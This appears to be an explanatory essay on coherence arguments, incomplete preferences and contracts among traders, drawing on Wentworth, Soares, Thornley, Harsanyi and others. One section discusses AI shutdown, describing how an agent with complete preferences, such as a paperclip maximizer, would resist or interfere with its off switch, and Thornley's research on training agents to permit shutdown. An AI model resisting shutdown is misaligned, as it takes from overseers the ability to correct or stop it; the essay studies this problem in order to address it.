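An example with a coin flip shows how far each position is right. An agent scores outcomes on safety and speed but has no exchange rate between them. If the coin lands heads, the agent can trade 1 point of speed for 3 points of safety. If it lands tails, the agent can trade 1 point of safety for 3 points of speed.

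| Plan | Expected safety | Expected speed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only on heads | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only on tails | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both trades | 1 | 1 |

An agent that keeps what it has refuses both trades, although accepting both would be better on each score. The other three plans are undominated. Someone who valued a point of safety at more than 3 points of speed would accept only on heads, and someone who valued a point of speed at more than 3 points of safety would accept only on tails. Anyone in between would accept both. So an agent that follows any undominated plan acts like a maximizer with a fixed exchange rate between safety and speed. This holds generally for plans judged on a list of scores, provided that the agent can also choose between plans by lottery.

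The agent also has to choose its plan before the coin toss. If it waited until after the toss and then chose arbitrarily, it might refuse whichever trade came up. Each refusal is part of some acceptable plan, but refusing in both cases is the one plan it should avoid.

So Wentworth is right about an agent that has already chosen its plan, at least for the events the plan covers, but Petersen is right that the agent's preferences don't determine the plan. Even if we add 0.1 to both scores for accepting both trades, the agent may still accept only on heads. Two copies of the agent could act like maximizers of different utility functions for the rest of their existence. We could then conclude from the coherence argument that a capable machine will resemble some maximizer, but we couldn't conclude which one, or that an observer could find a single utility function by watching several copies.

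If some agent with complete preferences would have done the same thing, it is simpler to build that maximizer directly, because it never has to remember what it refused or planned. This is a good argument when the two agents would behave identically, but they differ in what they will pay for. The woman won't spend a dollar to make the albums more likely than the piano or the reverse, and she still won't after someone has tuned the piano. An agent that had been indifferent between the albums and the piano might then spend the dollar.

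### Gaps by design: AI that permits shutdown

Thornley's proposal for AI that lets people switch it off depends on this difference. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either a longer or a shorter existence, and so has a reason to interfere with its off switch. It would be neutral only if it valued the two exactly equally, and any improvement to either one would end that neutrality. Thornley therefore wants agents that have preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. By "no preference" Thornley means that the agent chooses at random. Developers would train agents to do this by giving them less reward when they keep choosing the same length.

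No improvement to a life makes the agent prefer it to a life of a different length. Lives of different lengths therefore fall into the separate classes that Petersen's limit on trammelling requires.

Wentworth feared that such an agent would pick a plan at the start and then defend it, sometimes by making sure that nobody pressed the button. The latest version of the proposal replies that a competent agent is never certain when someone will shut it down. Whatever it does, every length keeps some probability, so it never faces a straight choice between lengths. What it faces looks more like this:

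| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made if its life is short | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Paperclips made if its life is long | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximizer resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two actions for each length separately, finds that resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip either way, and allows shutdown. Under some further conditions, it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The gaps in its preferences affect what it wants but never leave it undecided in practice, and Thornley describes those preferences as "complete in deployment".

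In *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the training method on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The agents learned to randomize almost evenly between game lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) objects that this neutrality can make an agent give up large gains. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but pressing the button adds three more steps and lets the agent reach more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but a neutral agent does so only about half the time, even if the extra coins are very valuable.

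Thornley shows that neutral agents can still invest. If an agent is offered $1 now or $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between, it adds up what it would get in the shorter life and the longer one. Taking the money now gives 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting gives 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits. But if waiting paid only $1.50, the agent would take the dollar, although waiting is worth about $1.49 on average. Developers could reduce this loss by training the agent to give more weight to money in longer lives. They can't remove it entirely, because being neutral means ignoring the probability of shutdown.

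### Can a market use these rules?

Alice and Bob's market has a gap between the allocations D1 and D2. Alice is richer in D1, and Bob is richer in D2. If the market is in D1, an outsider could propose a sweetening pump. Alice would first give Bob 30 peppers and 30 mushrooms, which would move the market to D2. Bob would then give the goods back, and the outsider would give each trader an extra pepper.

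| | D1 | D2 | D1 with an extra pepper each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 12.68 | 10.82 | 12.70 |
| Bob's utility | 10.82 | 12.68 | 10.87 |

Both traders would gain from the whole sequence and would accept it as a single package, but the outsider offers it one step at a time, and Alice vetoes the first step.

The woman with the piano can easily avoid the same trap by taking the albums. If the second offer never comes, she is no worse off by her own standards. A single agent can therefore cross a gap without acting against its preferences. In a market, the gap exists because the two traders' preferences conflict, so at least one of them must accept a loss to cross it. Alice, for example, would give up half her wealth in the hope of getting it back along with one more pepper.

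Alice is right to be cautious. Once they are in D2, Bob would lose by returning the goods, and like Alice, he has a veto. Foresight doesn't help, because when Alice looks ahead, she sees that he would refuse. Neither of them is being irrational or forgetful.

If the market as a whole adopted the Caprice Rule, it would not stay in D1, since D1 with two extra peppers is better for both traders. But the rule would allow it to stop in D2, which is no worse than either of the other allocations in the market's own ranking. The woman loses nothing by stopping halfway, but the market could follow the rule perfectly and leave Alice with half of what she had. Before she agreed to the first step, Alice would need a guarantee that Bob would take the second.

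## The argument that traders would contract their way to a single utility function

Alice could get that guarantee from a contract. Soares argues that competent traders would sign one, or would find some other way to keep their vetoes from blocking a sure gain. In his dialogue, an outsider offers the market two trades. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the market gets nothing. If they had accepted both, Bob would have as many mushrooms as before and Alice would have 2 more peppers. She could then give Bob one of those peppers, so that each gained 1.

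### Side payments, fairness and tacit agreement

The traders don't need a contract in this case if they can pay each other on the spot. Suppose Alice and Bob are in D1, where a mushroom is worth 0.8 peppers to either of them. The first offer exchanges one pepper for mushrooms worth 1.6 peppers, so Bob can pay Alice 1.3 peppers and both gain. When the other offer arrives, Alice can pay Bob 2 of her 3 new peppers for his 2 mushrooms, and both gain again. The example therefore works only against a market that forbids such payments. Soares expects traders to fight to establish channels for them.

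The traders still have to decide how to divide the gain. Their utilities alone don't settle this, so Soares says they also need to know what each considers fair. One rule he suggests gives each person a utility halfway between their worst and best possible deals, which leads to the same division whatever scales we use to measure their utilities.

He then considers traders who cannot pay each other. A fair coin decides which of two offers the market receives. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. Their average gains depend on whether each vetoes the offer that would cost them a dollar.

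| | Bob accepts either offer | Bob vetoes his loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts either offer | $499,999.50 each | Alice −$0.50, Bob $500,000 |
| Alice vetoes her loss | Alice $500,000, Bob −$0.50 | $0 each |

Whatever Bob does, Alice is 50 cents better off on average if she keeps her veto, and the same is true of Bob. But if both keep their vetoes, each gives up almost half a million dollars. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate.

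An enforceable promise made before the coin toss would solve the problem, but Soares thinks smart traders wouldn't need one. Under standard decision theory, Alice should veto the offer that costs her a dollar, because the toss is over and Bob will never have to make the matching sacrifice. Soares prefers "logical" decision theories, in which an agent treats its decision as also determining the decision of anyone who reasons the same way. Under these theories, Alice follows the policy that would be best if both of them followed it, so she accepts the loss.

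Computer scientists have studied something similar in programs that can read each other's code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) argues that players who understand each other well enough to settle on an ordinary equilibrium could often reveal their code instead, and so do better in games like the prisoner's dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reports experiments in which more transparency between programs led to more cooperation. The early designs depended on exact matches between the programs' code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also notes that agents who can simulate each other may find new ways to make threats. Human traders cannot inspect each other's reasoning this way, so in ordinary markets the argument has to rely on contracts.

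### A contract about pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* works out the case for contracts with an example in which its two authors, John and David, share a pizza. Each can veto any swap, and their utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they allowed both swaps, they could get from mushroom to pepperoni, which would please them both.

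In the essay, the offers arrive at random. For a simple case, suppose a quarter of the time David and John have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy. Three-quarters of the time, they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Neither ever vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
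| John never vetoes, David yields one time in three | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

If they simply gave up their vetoes, David would lose, because he would have to part with anchovy three times as often as John had to accept it. The essay's solution is to randomize. John promises never to veto the anchovy offer. In return, David lets a die roll decide whether he gives up his veto over the pepperoni offer, with a one-in-three chance that he does. They then end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time, so both gain 0.25.

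### From one contract to a utility function

The essay calls preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Every preferential gap involves strong incompleteness. For the woman with the piano and the albums, A is the piano, B is the piano plus a dollar, and C is the albums.

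For any strongly incomplete preferences, some contract will be an improvement, as long as both kinds of offer sometimes arrive. In the pizza example, the chance of ending up with anchovy rises smoothly as John becomes more likely to yield, and falls smoothly as David does. If John always yields and David never does, they always end up with anchovy. If both always yield, they end up with it only a quarter of the time. So if John always yields, there must be some rate of yielding for David that keeps the chance at its original three-quarters, and that rate is one time in three. In other cases, anchovy might be more common than before even when both always yield, and then John would yield only some of the time.

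If more offers follow, a contract that changes which pizza they hold also changes which later swaps they can make. Wentworth and Lorell expect this to cause no trouble once the traders value each pizza partly for what it might lead to.

When no strong incompleteness is left, we can construct a utility function:

1. If the agent has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z, it has none between X and Z either. Otherwise it would rank X and Z while having no preference between Y and either of them, which is strong incompleteness.
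2. The options therefore fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a preference between any two options from different groups.
3. If one member of a group is better than some outside option, so are all the other members. Otherwise the outside option would be worse than one member and better than another, and by transitivity the agent would prefer the first member to the second.
4. So the groups form a single line, and each option's utility is its group's place in that line.

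Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable. As long as any strong incompleteness remains, the traders can sign another contract that benefits them all on average. Once no such contracts are left, the traders together have a single utility function.

One reader pointed out that the pizza contract can still miss sure gains. If David and John have mushroom and receive both offers in turn, they reach pepperoni only one time in three and otherwise stop at anchovy. Wentworth replied that the contract doesn't have to be the best one available. The argument requires only that some improvement exist whenever preferences are strongly incomplete.

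A more serious limitation is that the result is only a ranking of pizzas, which isn't enough to make the pair an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose someone offers them an even chance of sausage or cheese in exchange for an anchovy pizza. The gamble has an expected utility of 2 for each of them, which is better than anchovy for John but worse for David. Their contract doesn't cover gambles, so they would have to sign further contracts that do, which would in effect fix how much weight each man's utility gets.

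### Traders who look ahead only when they sign

David and John think about the future when they sign the contract, but then judge each offer as if no others would follow. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent and suggest two repairs. One is that a designer, evolution or a training process might make the commitment instead, by shaping the preferences of short-sighted traders so that they do well over time.

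Thornley objects that this is no longer the original coherence argument, which was supposed to show that agents would notice their own losses and change. A short-sighted agent never notices what it missed. A designer could also make the agent look ahead instead of completing its preferences. A single agent that looks ahead can leave its preferences incomplete and still avoid losses by following the Caprice Rule.

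Thornley also describes a case in which a commitment does not help. Suppose the woman with the piano and the albums is short-sighted, and two traps are equally likely. In one, choosing the albums leads to an offer to swap them for the piano and a dollar. In the other, choosing the piano leads to an offer to swap it for the albums and a dollar. She can't tell which trap she is in. If she chooses the piano with probability *p*, the probability that she chooses something she could have had with an extra dollar is

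½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

If she commits to the piano or to the albums, *p* changes but the answer does not. If the trap with the extra dollar for the piano had a 60% chance, always choosing the albums would reduce the probability to 40%. To reduce it further, the designer would have to make her look ahead.

A different commitment does help her. Suppose she normally tosses a coin to choose between the piano and the albums, and tosses another to decide whether to accept a later offer. She then gets the dollar a quarter of the time. If she commits to accepting any later offer that includes a dollar, she gets it half the time, and her chances of ending up with the piano or the albums remain equal. This commitment also makes her act as if she were indifferent between the two, so she has a utility function over these four options. Thornley's example shows that a utility function doesn't protect a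 short-sighted agent from dominated strategies, but the agent may still gain by acquiring one.

The second repair is to let the traders look ahead all the time. Suppose David and John have anchovy and believe there is an 80% chance that a vegetarian will soon offer them sausage for a mushroom pizza. To David, a mushroom pizza is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, which is more than the 3 he gets from anchovy. To John it is worth 3.6. Both would trade anchovy for mushroom, although David likes mushroom less.

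If they then learn that there are few vegetarians about, the value of the mushroom pizza falls again. A contract that fixed a ranking of pizzas would soon be out of date, so *Why Not Subagents?* suggests committing to a policy whose choices can change with time and new information. An outsider could not work out the pair's utility function just from which pizzas they accepted on a given day.

### Disagreement about future offers, and offers that never come

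For the contract to work, David and John must also have similar expectations. Suppose David believes that the anchovy offer has a 25% chance of coming, while John puts it at 60%. John loses 1 whenever he has to accept anchovy and gains 2 whenever David lets the pepperoni offer through. John therefore expects to benefit only if David yields more than 75% of the time, but David expects to lose more than he gains if he yields more than two-thirds of the time. No rate suits both of them, though they could still gain by betting on which offer will come.

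If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, David has nothing to give John in return for accepting anchovy, and the gap in their preferences remains. One reader of the essay described another version of this problem, in which the swaps that would benefit David and John on average include bringing one of them back from the dead.

Another reader replied that such a pair still acts like a maximizer. We can give mushroom and anchovy the same utility and pepperoni a higher one. These utilities wrongly imply that the pair would accept pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, but nobody will ever make that offer. The reply preserves the theorem by restricting the utility function to offers the pair receives. Such a function would be poor at predicting what the pair would do if a new trading partner arrived.

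### Agreeing on the terms

David and John could also accept rates other than one in three. With the original 25% chance of the anchovy offer, John gains if David yields more than one time in six, and David gains if he yields less than two times in three. David wants the lowest possible rate and John wants the highest. Wentworth and Lorell write that "all we have left is a bargaining problem", and they acknowledge that the bargaining might break down.

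Soares's halfway rule would set the rate at five in twelve, where David and John each get half the value of the best deal the other could still accept. Their best deals are worth 0.375 to David and 0.75 to John.

However, the rule depends on what the two men say about their tastes. If David pretended that anchovy was worth 5 to him, the highest rate he seemed able to accept would fall from two-thirds to four-ninths, and the halfway rate would fall from 0.42 to about 0.31. John could push it back up by claiming to like mushroom almost as much as pepperoni. A rate of one in three remains acceptable however much they exaggerate, as long as they rank the toppings honestly, because it only replaces mushroom with pepperoni. So doubts about how strong people's preferences are may stop them from agreeing on a fair contract, but don't rule out every improvement.

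Private information is more harmful when the traders don't know whether a deal would benefit them both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. If either of them might value it more, no voluntary procedure can always get the object to the person who does, unless an outsider subsidizes it. In a standard example, both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1. Even the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 cents above the seller's, and about 16% of the possible gain is lost. Similar problems can arise in negotiations such as those over patents and employment, which *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) discusses.

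In a market for ordinary goods, this loss shrinks toward zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But for something that everyone has to share, such as a pizza with a single topping or most committee decisions, the problem gets worse in larger groups. The contract argument is therefore more convincing for large markets in ordinary goods than for large committees.

Talks can also fail because people disagree about what will happen without a deal. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, each gets −9. A driver who is sure that the other will swerve won't sign anything worth less than 5. If both are sure, they can't agree, because they would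 need at least 10 between them and no outcome gives them more than 6 in total.

They propose a way for both drivers to gain without settling the dispute. The drivers write down their moves instead of making them. Both then swerve, and they pay each other so that each ends up with what the written moves would have given them. If both write "dare", each pays 12 to an outsider, which leaves each with the −9 of a crash. The outsider buys the right to this money in advance, and the drivers split the price. An outsider who thought each driver had a 1/6 chance of writing "dare" would pay up to 2/3 for it. The written game has the same payoffs as the real one, so neither driver has a reason to play it differently.

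Such an agreement makes both drivers better off but doesn't decide which of them gives way, so the pair still has no single ranking of the outcomes. There may also be several such agreements to choose from. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on random games, allowing payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which agreement to use.

### Keeping the agreement

David and John sign before they know which offer will come. If someone then offers them anchovy for their mushroom pizza, John loses 1 by keeping his promise and David owes him nothing in return, so John is tempted to break it. Alice would face the same temptation if she had agreed to share a windfall and then received most of it herself.

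The reader who raised the example about death also imagined David and John dying on a desert island, where a boat may come with room for only one of them. The reader expected the bargaining to break down and one man to kill the other. Yet they could agree in advance to draw lots, which would give each an even chance of survival and be better for both than blocking each other's rescue. But the loser would have no reason to honor the agreement once the boat arrived.

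*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses these commitment problems as an important cause of failed cooperation, and cites research arguing that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of commitment problems or a lack of information. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate achieves nothing, because the other player still does better by refusing. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does would solve the dilemma. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional promises require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

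People mostly rely on courts and reputations instead, which work better for some contracts than for others. When the parties have different beliefs, their contract is partly a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) adds that the contract will succeed only if they are still willing to uphold it once they know who won.

Contracts also cost money to write and enforce. If the pizza contract is worth 25 cents to each man, legal fees of more than 50 cents would wipe out the gain. A large market would need contracts covering an enormous number of possible events, most of which will never happen. The theorem shows that a beneficial contract exists, but not that its benefits exceed the cost of writing and enforcing it.

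Some people would refuse to fill a gap in their preferences even if it cost nothing. A reader of a related essay imagined a man who is about to have children. Once he has them, he will refuse to exchange them for different but equally good children plus half a cent. He could take a pill now that would make him indifferent, so that he would accept such trades, but the idea horrifies him. He will refuse because he will be attached to his particular children, and he does not want to lose that attachment.

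### "Why aren't you rich yet?"

Wentworth and Lorell use their argument to challenge economists: "if there's no representative agent, then why aren't you rich yet?" If a market's preferences have gaps, contracts that filled them would benefit everyone, and whoever arranged the contracts could take a share of the gains. If no one can make money this way, the gaps must already be gone, and economists should be able to say what the market's utility function is. One reader pictured an entrepreneur visiting neighbors who keep vetoing each other's building projects. The entrepreneur sells them a deal in which each gives up certain vetoes with carefully chosen probabilities.

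The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the gains exist but nobody can collect them. The entrepreneur doesn't know how much each neighbor minds each project, and has to stop them from going back on the deal. Hiring a broker doesn't avoid Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, because the result applies to every voluntary procedure that brings in no outside money. An economist could therefore be right that a market has gaps and still be unable to profit from them.

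Economists also often mean something else when they deny that a market has a representative agent. They may mean that its total demand depends on who is rich, which Gorman's condition rules out. This can be true even when traders have no profitable contracts left to sign. For example, if Alice and Bob are in D1 and expect no further offers, they have nothing to gain from a contract, but they still fail Gorman's condition. If they had signed a contract covering every possible event, their joint utility function would depend on the contract's terms, so an economist could not work it out from their tastes alone.

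The challenge is stronger where the obstacles are small. Insurance policies, partnerships and futures contracts let people agree in advance on how to share gains and losses, and many firms make money by arranging them. These agreements have probably filled at least some of the gaps in real markets. Wentworth wrote in reply to a reader that he would be very curious to know whether selection pressures had already turned markets into something close to a utility maximizer.

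### Real markets and organisms

In the dialogue, Wentworth's side accepts that ideal traders would not pass up sure gains, but doubts that this tells us much about existing systems. The pancreas and the thalamus will not start exchanging ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, on better terms just because ideal traders would. Even the best financial markets are full of people who coordinate badly. Wentworth's side therefore thinks that inexploitability describes most existing systems better than a utility function does, and bets that this is true of most humans too.

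Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. They still disagree about how much this matters. Soares is interested in systems much more capable than any we have now, and says it is no coincidence that artificial intelligence threatens human survival and pancreases don't. Wentworth's side hopes that studying bacteria and markets will teach us things that also apply to humans and AI. It adds that to find out what humans value, we need a theory that describes humans, not one of how an ideal intelligence would behave.

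One reader thought that markets and organisms should not be grouped together. A person given a successful hedge fund trader's choices and resources would make less money than the trader, but could probably manage a bacterium's energy supply about as well as the bacterium does, given the same information. Traders also look for better deals, which a pancreas cannot do, so we should expect markets to fill their gaps sooner than organs do.

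But Wentworth and Lorell's later suggestion that evolution could make the commitments weakens the contrast. Natural selection can favor bodies that waste less energy even though organs can't understand or negotiate contracts. If two organs kept blocking exchanges that would help the organism, a mutation that stopped the blocking could spread. Organs also have less to gain than traders from breaking an agreement, because none survives the death of the body, whereas Alice can grow rich while Bob goes hungry.

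## Groups whose members differ in beliefs or patience

David and John found it harder to agree on a contract once they disagreed about how likely the anchovy offer was. Traders in real markets often disagree about the future, and some are willing to wait longer than others. Either difference makes it harder for a group to act as a single utility maximizer, even if its members can sign any contract.

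### Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest case is a group whose members agree on every probability. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if every member maximizes expected utility, and the group does so too while respecting unanimity, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Respecting unanimity means that if every member finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group. For David and John, the proof goes as follows:

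1. Describe each lottery by a pair of numbers, David's expected utility and John's.
2. If two lotteries have the same pair, both men are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. Its expected utility therefore depends only on the pair.
3. A coin toss between two lotteries has a pair halfway between theirs, and the group's expected utility is also halfway. The same is true at any other odds, so the group's expected utility is a linear function of the pair.
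4. It is therefore David's expected utility times one weight, plus John's times another, plus a constant. Neither weight is negative, because the group must accept whatever helps one man and makes no difference to the other.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. David and John disagreed, for example, about swapping an anchovy pizza, worth 3 to David and 1 to John, for a gamble worth 2 to each of them. If David's weight is *w* and John's is 1 − *w*, the pizza is worth 3*w* + (1 − *w*) to the group, so the group takes the gamble only if David's weight is at most one-half. A group with vetoes never has to choose a weight. It has a preferential gap between the pizza and the gamble, and the theorem covers only groups without gaps.

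### Why a group cannot respect conflicting beliefs

Suppose Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They agree about the chances of coin tosses, so Harsanyi's theorem still gives the group a weighted sum of their utilities. What probability should the group assign to a red cake?

Alice would like a bet that gains her 1 unit of utility if the cake is red and costs her 8 if it is green, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1. If the bet doesn't affect Bob, the group must accept it. With a probability *q* for red, this requires

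*q* − 8(1 − *q*) ≥ 0, so *q* ≥ 8/9

unless Alice's weight is zero. The mirror-image bet for Bob requires *q* ≤ 1/9 unless Bob's weight is zero. No probability meets both conditions, so the group has to ignore somebody. If it ignores Bob, it no longer cares whether he gets a free pepper, which violates the stronger rule that a group should prefer anything that helps one member and harms none.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved in general that, under some technical restrictions, only dictatorship satisfies the weaker unanimity conditions and nothing satisfies the stronger one. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, had similarly shown that if a group forms its beliefs and its values separately, respects unanimity and always chooses efficiently, only one member's beliefs can count.

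Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, think the unanimity condition is at fault. They imagine two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. To each man, winning is worth 1, not fighting 0 and losing −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so both expect 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and prefer to fight. Yet their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. They agree only because their opposite tastes and opposite beliefs cancel out, which Mongin called spurious unanimity. If a group has to respect unanimous indifference only between options for which everyone agrees on the chances of each outcome, it can take weighted averages of both utilities and beliefs.

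This is a sensible rule for a government, but a market can't adopt it. Nobody in a market has the job of asking whether two people agree for good reasons, so the duel goes ahead unless one of the gentlemen vetoes it.

### Members who are unsure of their beliefs

Gaps in the group's preferences might solve the problem. Suppose each member has a range of beliefs and accepts a bet only if it looks good under every belief in that range. If Alice's probability for red ranges from 40% to 90% and Bob's from 10% to 60%, the group can give weight to both by using beliefs between 40% and 60%, where their ranges overlap.

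But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlapping beliefs aren't enough when people find some beliefs in their range more plausible than others. The group must then ignore someone unless all its members share a most plausible belief, even if they differ only slightly.

A group might also want to respect its members' doubts by not ranking one option at least as high as another when no member does. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that this causes problems even between people with identical ranges of belief. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform whose effect depends on which of two states is true. Ann gets 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, while Bob gets −70 in the first and 30 in the second. Keeping the present policy gives both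 of them 0.

Ann and Bob both think the first state has a probability between 20% and 80%. At 80% the reform is worth 10 to Ann, and at 20% it is worth 10 to Bob, so neither will say that the present policy is at least as good as the reform. But the reform's total value is −40 in either state, so a group that gives them equal weight must say so. This is spurious unanimity again, except that the two politicians now rely on different parts of the same range of probabilities.

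### Shifting weight toward the better predictor

In *Servant of Many Masters*, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell drop the requirement that the group have a single belief. They ask what instructions Alice and Bob should give to a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.

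A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot do this. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, she gets the whole cake whatever its color, and if it is below 1/3, Bob does. Between those weights, the robot splits the cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot can break the tie either way, but one person still expects no more than 20.

The efficient policy uses weights that change. Since the robot can also choose between policies at random, every efficient policy maximizes *w*ₐEₐ[*U*ₐ] + *w*_bE_b[*U*_b] for some starting weights, where each person's expectation uses that person's own beliefs. We can split this sum according to what the robot might observe:

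Σ*ₒ* ( *w*ₐPₐ(*o*)Eₐ[*U*ₐ | *o*] + *w*_bP_b(*o*)E_b[*U*_b | *o*] )

Here Pₐ(*o*) is the probability that Alice gave to observation *o*. The robot can choose separately what to do after each observation, so it should make each bracket as large as possible. After seeing *o*, it therefore maximizes a weighted sum in which each person's weight has been multiplied by the probability that person gave to *o*. Rescaled so that the weights add up to 1, Alice's new weight is

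*w*ₐPₐ(*o*) / ( *w*ₐPₐ(*o*) + *w*_bP_b(*o*) )

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If Alice had given red only a 60% chance and Bob 40%, her weight would rise to 0.6 and the robot would still split the cake. Two independent signals that each favored her by 60% to 40% would raise her weight to 0.69, and she would get the whole cake. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an earlier version of the work, gives the general rule that the machine should judge what serves each person by that person's own beliefs and shift priority toward whoever better predicts the machine's inputs.

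In one sense, the robot is still a single maximizer. It makes the same choices as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would if a hidden coin toss at the start had picked one of two worlds. In one world Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, and in the other the same goes for Bob. The shifting weights would be that maximizer's probabilities for how the coin landed.

However, no such coin exists, and without it the robot has no single belief about the cake. It will bet Alice's share on red at nine-to-one odds and Bob's share on green at the same odds. It also acts as if the cake's color affected how much each person's pleasure mattered, although neither cares about the color. The robot avoids the impossibility theorem only because it doesn't combine one probability for each event with one utility for each outcome.

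Their agreement is also spurious, like the gentlemen's. The bet always produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake always produces 40. Whatever the true chance of red, one of them can expect no more than 15 from the bet. Critch and Russell assume that each knows what the other believes and still doesn't change their mind.

### Traders who bet to maximize log wealth

A market can shift weight in this way without a robot, because people who disagree can bet. If they don't bet with each other, an outsider can profit from their disagreement. He could sell Alice a ticket that pays $1 if the cake is red, and Bob one that pays $1 if it is green, for 80 cents each. He would collect $1.60 and pay out $1 whichever color the cake was. This profit disappears once Alice and Bob have bet with each other until both would pay the same price for any given ticket.

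Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyze a betting market in which everyone maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs *m*, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 1 − *m*. Just as Alice always spent two-thirds of her wealth on peppers, a trader with wealth *w* who gives rain a probability *p* spends *pw* on rain tickets and the rest on dry tickets. If it rains, the trader ends up with

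*w* × *p*/*m*

The traders only bet with one another, so their total wealth stays the same. If we measure each trader's wealth as a share of the total, the shares after rain must still add up to 1. So Σ *wᵢpᵢ*/*m* = 1, and the price is

*m* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

The market's probability of rain is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If it rains, each trader's share of the wealth changes according to Bayes' rule, with the share in place of the probability that the trader is right.

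For example, let Alice and Bob start with $50 each. Every day, Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 40%.

| Weather so far | Alice's wealth | Bob's wealth | Price of the next rain ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0.60 |
| Rain | $66.67 | $33.33 | $0.67 |
| Dry | $25.00 | $75.00 | $0.50 |
| Rain, rain | $80.00 | $20.00 | $0.72 |
| One of each, in either order | $40.00 | $60.00 | $0.56 |
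| Dry, dry | $10.00 | $90.00 | $0.44 |

Neither trader learns anything, but the price changes exactly as a single Bayesian's opinion would if that person began by thinking Alice and Bob equally likely to be right. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who had given it a probability of about two-thirds.

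The market also predicts nearly as well as its best trader. A trader's final share of the wealth is their starting share, times the probability they gave to the full sequence of outcomes, divided by the probability the market gave it. Since no share can exceed 1, if two traders start with equal wealth, the market gives the actual sequence of weather at least half the probability that the better trader gave it, however long the betting lasts.

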